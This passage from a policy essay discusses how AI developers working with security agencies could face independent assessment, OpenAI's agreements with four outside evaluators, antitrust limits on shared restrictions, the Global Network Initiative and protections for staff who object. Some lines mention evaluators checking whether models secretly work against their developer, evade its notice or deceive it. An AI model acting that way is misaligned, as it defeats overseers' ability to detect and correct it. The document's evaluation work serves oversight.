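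Liu proposes that the Defense Department appoint some of its federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, to assess the standards. These centres already have secure buildings and staff who know the subject. Their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they don't rely on money from the developers whose models they would assess. The agencies would still make the final decision. Liu accepts that the extra step would take time and money but thinks both are manageable.

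The proposal would make the assessment centres independent of the developers, but not of the Defense Department, which sponsors them and includes the NSA. A centre might readily correct a technical error in the benchmark, but it would find it harder to report that its sponsor had used a test to collect intelligence. A centre that also answered to Congress or a civil testing body would be more independent.

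Liu also proposes that NIST, after consulting the NSA and CISA, publish criteria for choosing the trusted partners that get early access to covered models. The criteria would be based on what an organisation does. A rural hospital could then see whether it qualified, and a company that officials had turned down could cite the criteria to contest the decision. The government could publish the criteria and still keep its partners' names secret.

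In November OpenAI chose private assessors instead, signing agreements with four organisations that will study its models during training and internal use. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September to give outside evaluators access like an employee's, but the blogger thezvi writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the terms are narrower.

| Evaluator | What it will examine | Terms |
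|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, with two published reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour | Six weeks, with no publication of results about internal-only models |
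| Goodfire | What happens inside models as they train | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some published findings |

Apollo's terms with OpenAI have some good features. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. If Apollo learns something from an employee and can't establish it independently, it needs OpenAI's formal confirmation before publishing it. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

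Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that OpenAI selects which employees Apollo may interview and must approve the researchers Transluce meets. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, but the published terms support the criticism. A company hiding a problem could steer the assessors away from anyone who knew about it. After the attack on Hugging Face, outside researchers also had only six days at OpenAI and so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they found less reliable than people.

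OpenAI has more limited aims for outside testing than its critics do. Its *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes independent evaluations as a supplement to the company's own. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI says the new agreements also support its commitments under the White House accord, so it is offering private assessment partly to satisfy the government.

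Private assessors can do much of this work in place of a security agency. They don't need state secrets to find out whether a model deceives its developer, and they have no missions that would give them a reason to keep a copy of the model. According to METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, METR takes no payment for its evaluations, though developers have given it access to their models and free use of them. It has also tested DeepSeek's models without the company's help. But private assessors can't check a bomb design against classified data or know what foreign spies are doing, and they can't force a developer to give them access. OpenAI's four agreements also don't cover how government customers use its models, so they don't resolve the question of complicity.

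### A fixed term and a way out

When a contract expires after a year, the developer must decide whether to renew it, and has a set date for comparing the agency's requests with its own original policy. A fixed term also helps when new officials take over an agency, because the developer can leave at the end of the term without proving that the officials have done anything wrong.

A fair contract would continue the service for a few months while the agency found a replacement. The agency would then delete its copies, or the copies would stop working without a new digital key.

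Trump's memorandum of June 2026 makes such a key very hard to obtain. A developer may find it easier to finish its contract and then decline to renew. The agency might keep using the old copy, but without updates the model would soon be outdated.

An exit clause is of little use to a developer that can't afford to leave. Before signing, the developer's board could limit the share of revenue that may come from security agencies and write down what would make the company withdraw. The Red Cross publishes its conditions for breaking confidentiality, and a developer could publish its conditions for ending a contract.

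### The same terms from every developer

Israel's reported plan to move its recordings to Amazon illustrates the weakness of restrictions imposed by only one company. If each of the eight companies with agreements for the Pentagon's classified networks had an independent 80 per cent chance of insisting on a restriction, the chance that all eight would insist would be about 17 per cent. At 95 per cent each, it would be about 66 per cent. If the companies agreed to insist on the same restriction, it would be much harder for an agency to get round it by changing supplier.

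An agreement among developers on surveillance limits might be illegal under American competition law, which prohibits companies from agreeing to restrain trade. A joint refusal to deal with a customer can count as a boycott. In 1983 about 100 Washington lawyers who defended poor people refused new cases until the city paid them more. They argued that better pay would give their clients a better defence, but the Supreme Court ruled against them in 1990. In 1978 it had rejected engineers' argument that their ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe buildings. A court might be more lenient if the developers' agreement did not cover prices, but safety would not by itself be a defence.

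Developers have safer ways to reach similar terms. Each can publish its own terms and let the others decide separately whether to copy them. They can lobby Congress together for a law that binds everyone, since American law generally protects joint petitions to the government. The Justice Department can also say in advance whether it would challenge a plan. The Defense Production Act lets officials sponsor agreements between companies and gives participants a defence against competition claims. That might work for testing standards, but an administration that rejects use restrictions is unlikely to sponsor an agreement to impose them. OpenAI took another route when it asked the Pentagon to offer OpenAI's terms to every developer, which would have left the decision to the Pentagon.

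Internet companies have adopted common principles before. After criticism over the jailing of Shi Tao and other cases, Yahoo, Google and Microsoft joined human rights groups, investors and academics in 2008 to launch the Global Network Initiative. Member companies promise to interpret government demands for data narrowly, challenge those that seem unlawful, and be open with users where the law allows. Every few years, an outside assessor examines how each company handled real cases. The initiative's board, which includes people from outside the industry, then decides whether the company is making a good-faith effort and improving.

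A staff member facing an official's demand therefore has a procedure to follow, and human rights groups can question companies in private. Amnesty International took part in the early talks but declined to join because it thought the principles were too weak. The companies also choose their assessors from an approved list and pay them, and the public sees little of what the assessors find.

Secrecy was a more serious problem. Yahoo began handing data to the NSA in the year the initiative started, but the other members could not learn of this until Snowden's leaks in 2013. EFF resigned that October, saying it could not take part without knowing what compromises the companies had to make. The following year, the initiative reported from its first full assessments that all three founding companies were complying, although the assessors had been unable to examine secret American surveillance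 demands. An AI version would need assessors with security clearances, and it would have to cover what developers sell to governments as well as what governments demand from them.

### What staff can do

Employees sometimes learn about a misuse before anyone else outside the agency does. The Guardian's reporting drew partly on leaked Microsoft documents, and a campaign called No Azure for Apartheid staged repeated protests against the company, according to Arab News' *Microsoft to tighten human rights controls following inquiry into Israel's use* (2026). EFF credits workers, journalists and campaigners for Microsoft's response. Nobody can separate their effects, but shareholders did less. Ynet's *Microsoft changes its human rights policy following review of IDF's use* reports that in December 2025 they rejected a proposal to assess whether the company's human rights checks worked.

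Employees who object can lose their jobs. Microsoft fired several protesters in 2025, including some who had occupied Smith's office. It has since opened a channel for staff to anonymously report concerns about how customers use its technology. This is an improvement, but staff may not trust a channel the company runs, and the sender would be easy to guess in a team of five engineers with clearances.

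A developer could promise in its employment contracts never to punish staff who take a concern to an inspector general or a congressional intelligence committee, both of which can lawfully receive classified information. Existing legal protection for whistleblowers is patchy. California's SB 53 protects employees who assess the gravest risks if they report dangers to the authorities, but its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government. It may therefore not protect an engineer worried about a legal but abusive surveillance programme. Someone who leaks classified evidence to a newspaper risks prison, whatever the evidence shows.

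OpenAI recently fired three safety researchers who had worked closely with METR on its Hugging Face report, ostensibly for improperly sharing information with outside collaborators. All three say the terms OpenAI has given its new evaluators make it easy to hide problems. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, the researchers who remain may now hesitate to tell an assessor anything their managers have not approved.

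Resignation is the last resort for employees who object, and it works best when the company can't easily replace them. The dozen resignations at Google over Project Maven mattered more because thousands of colleagues had signed a letter opposing the project. An engineer who quits alone over classified work may be unable to say why, and the company loses someone who might have objected to the next request.
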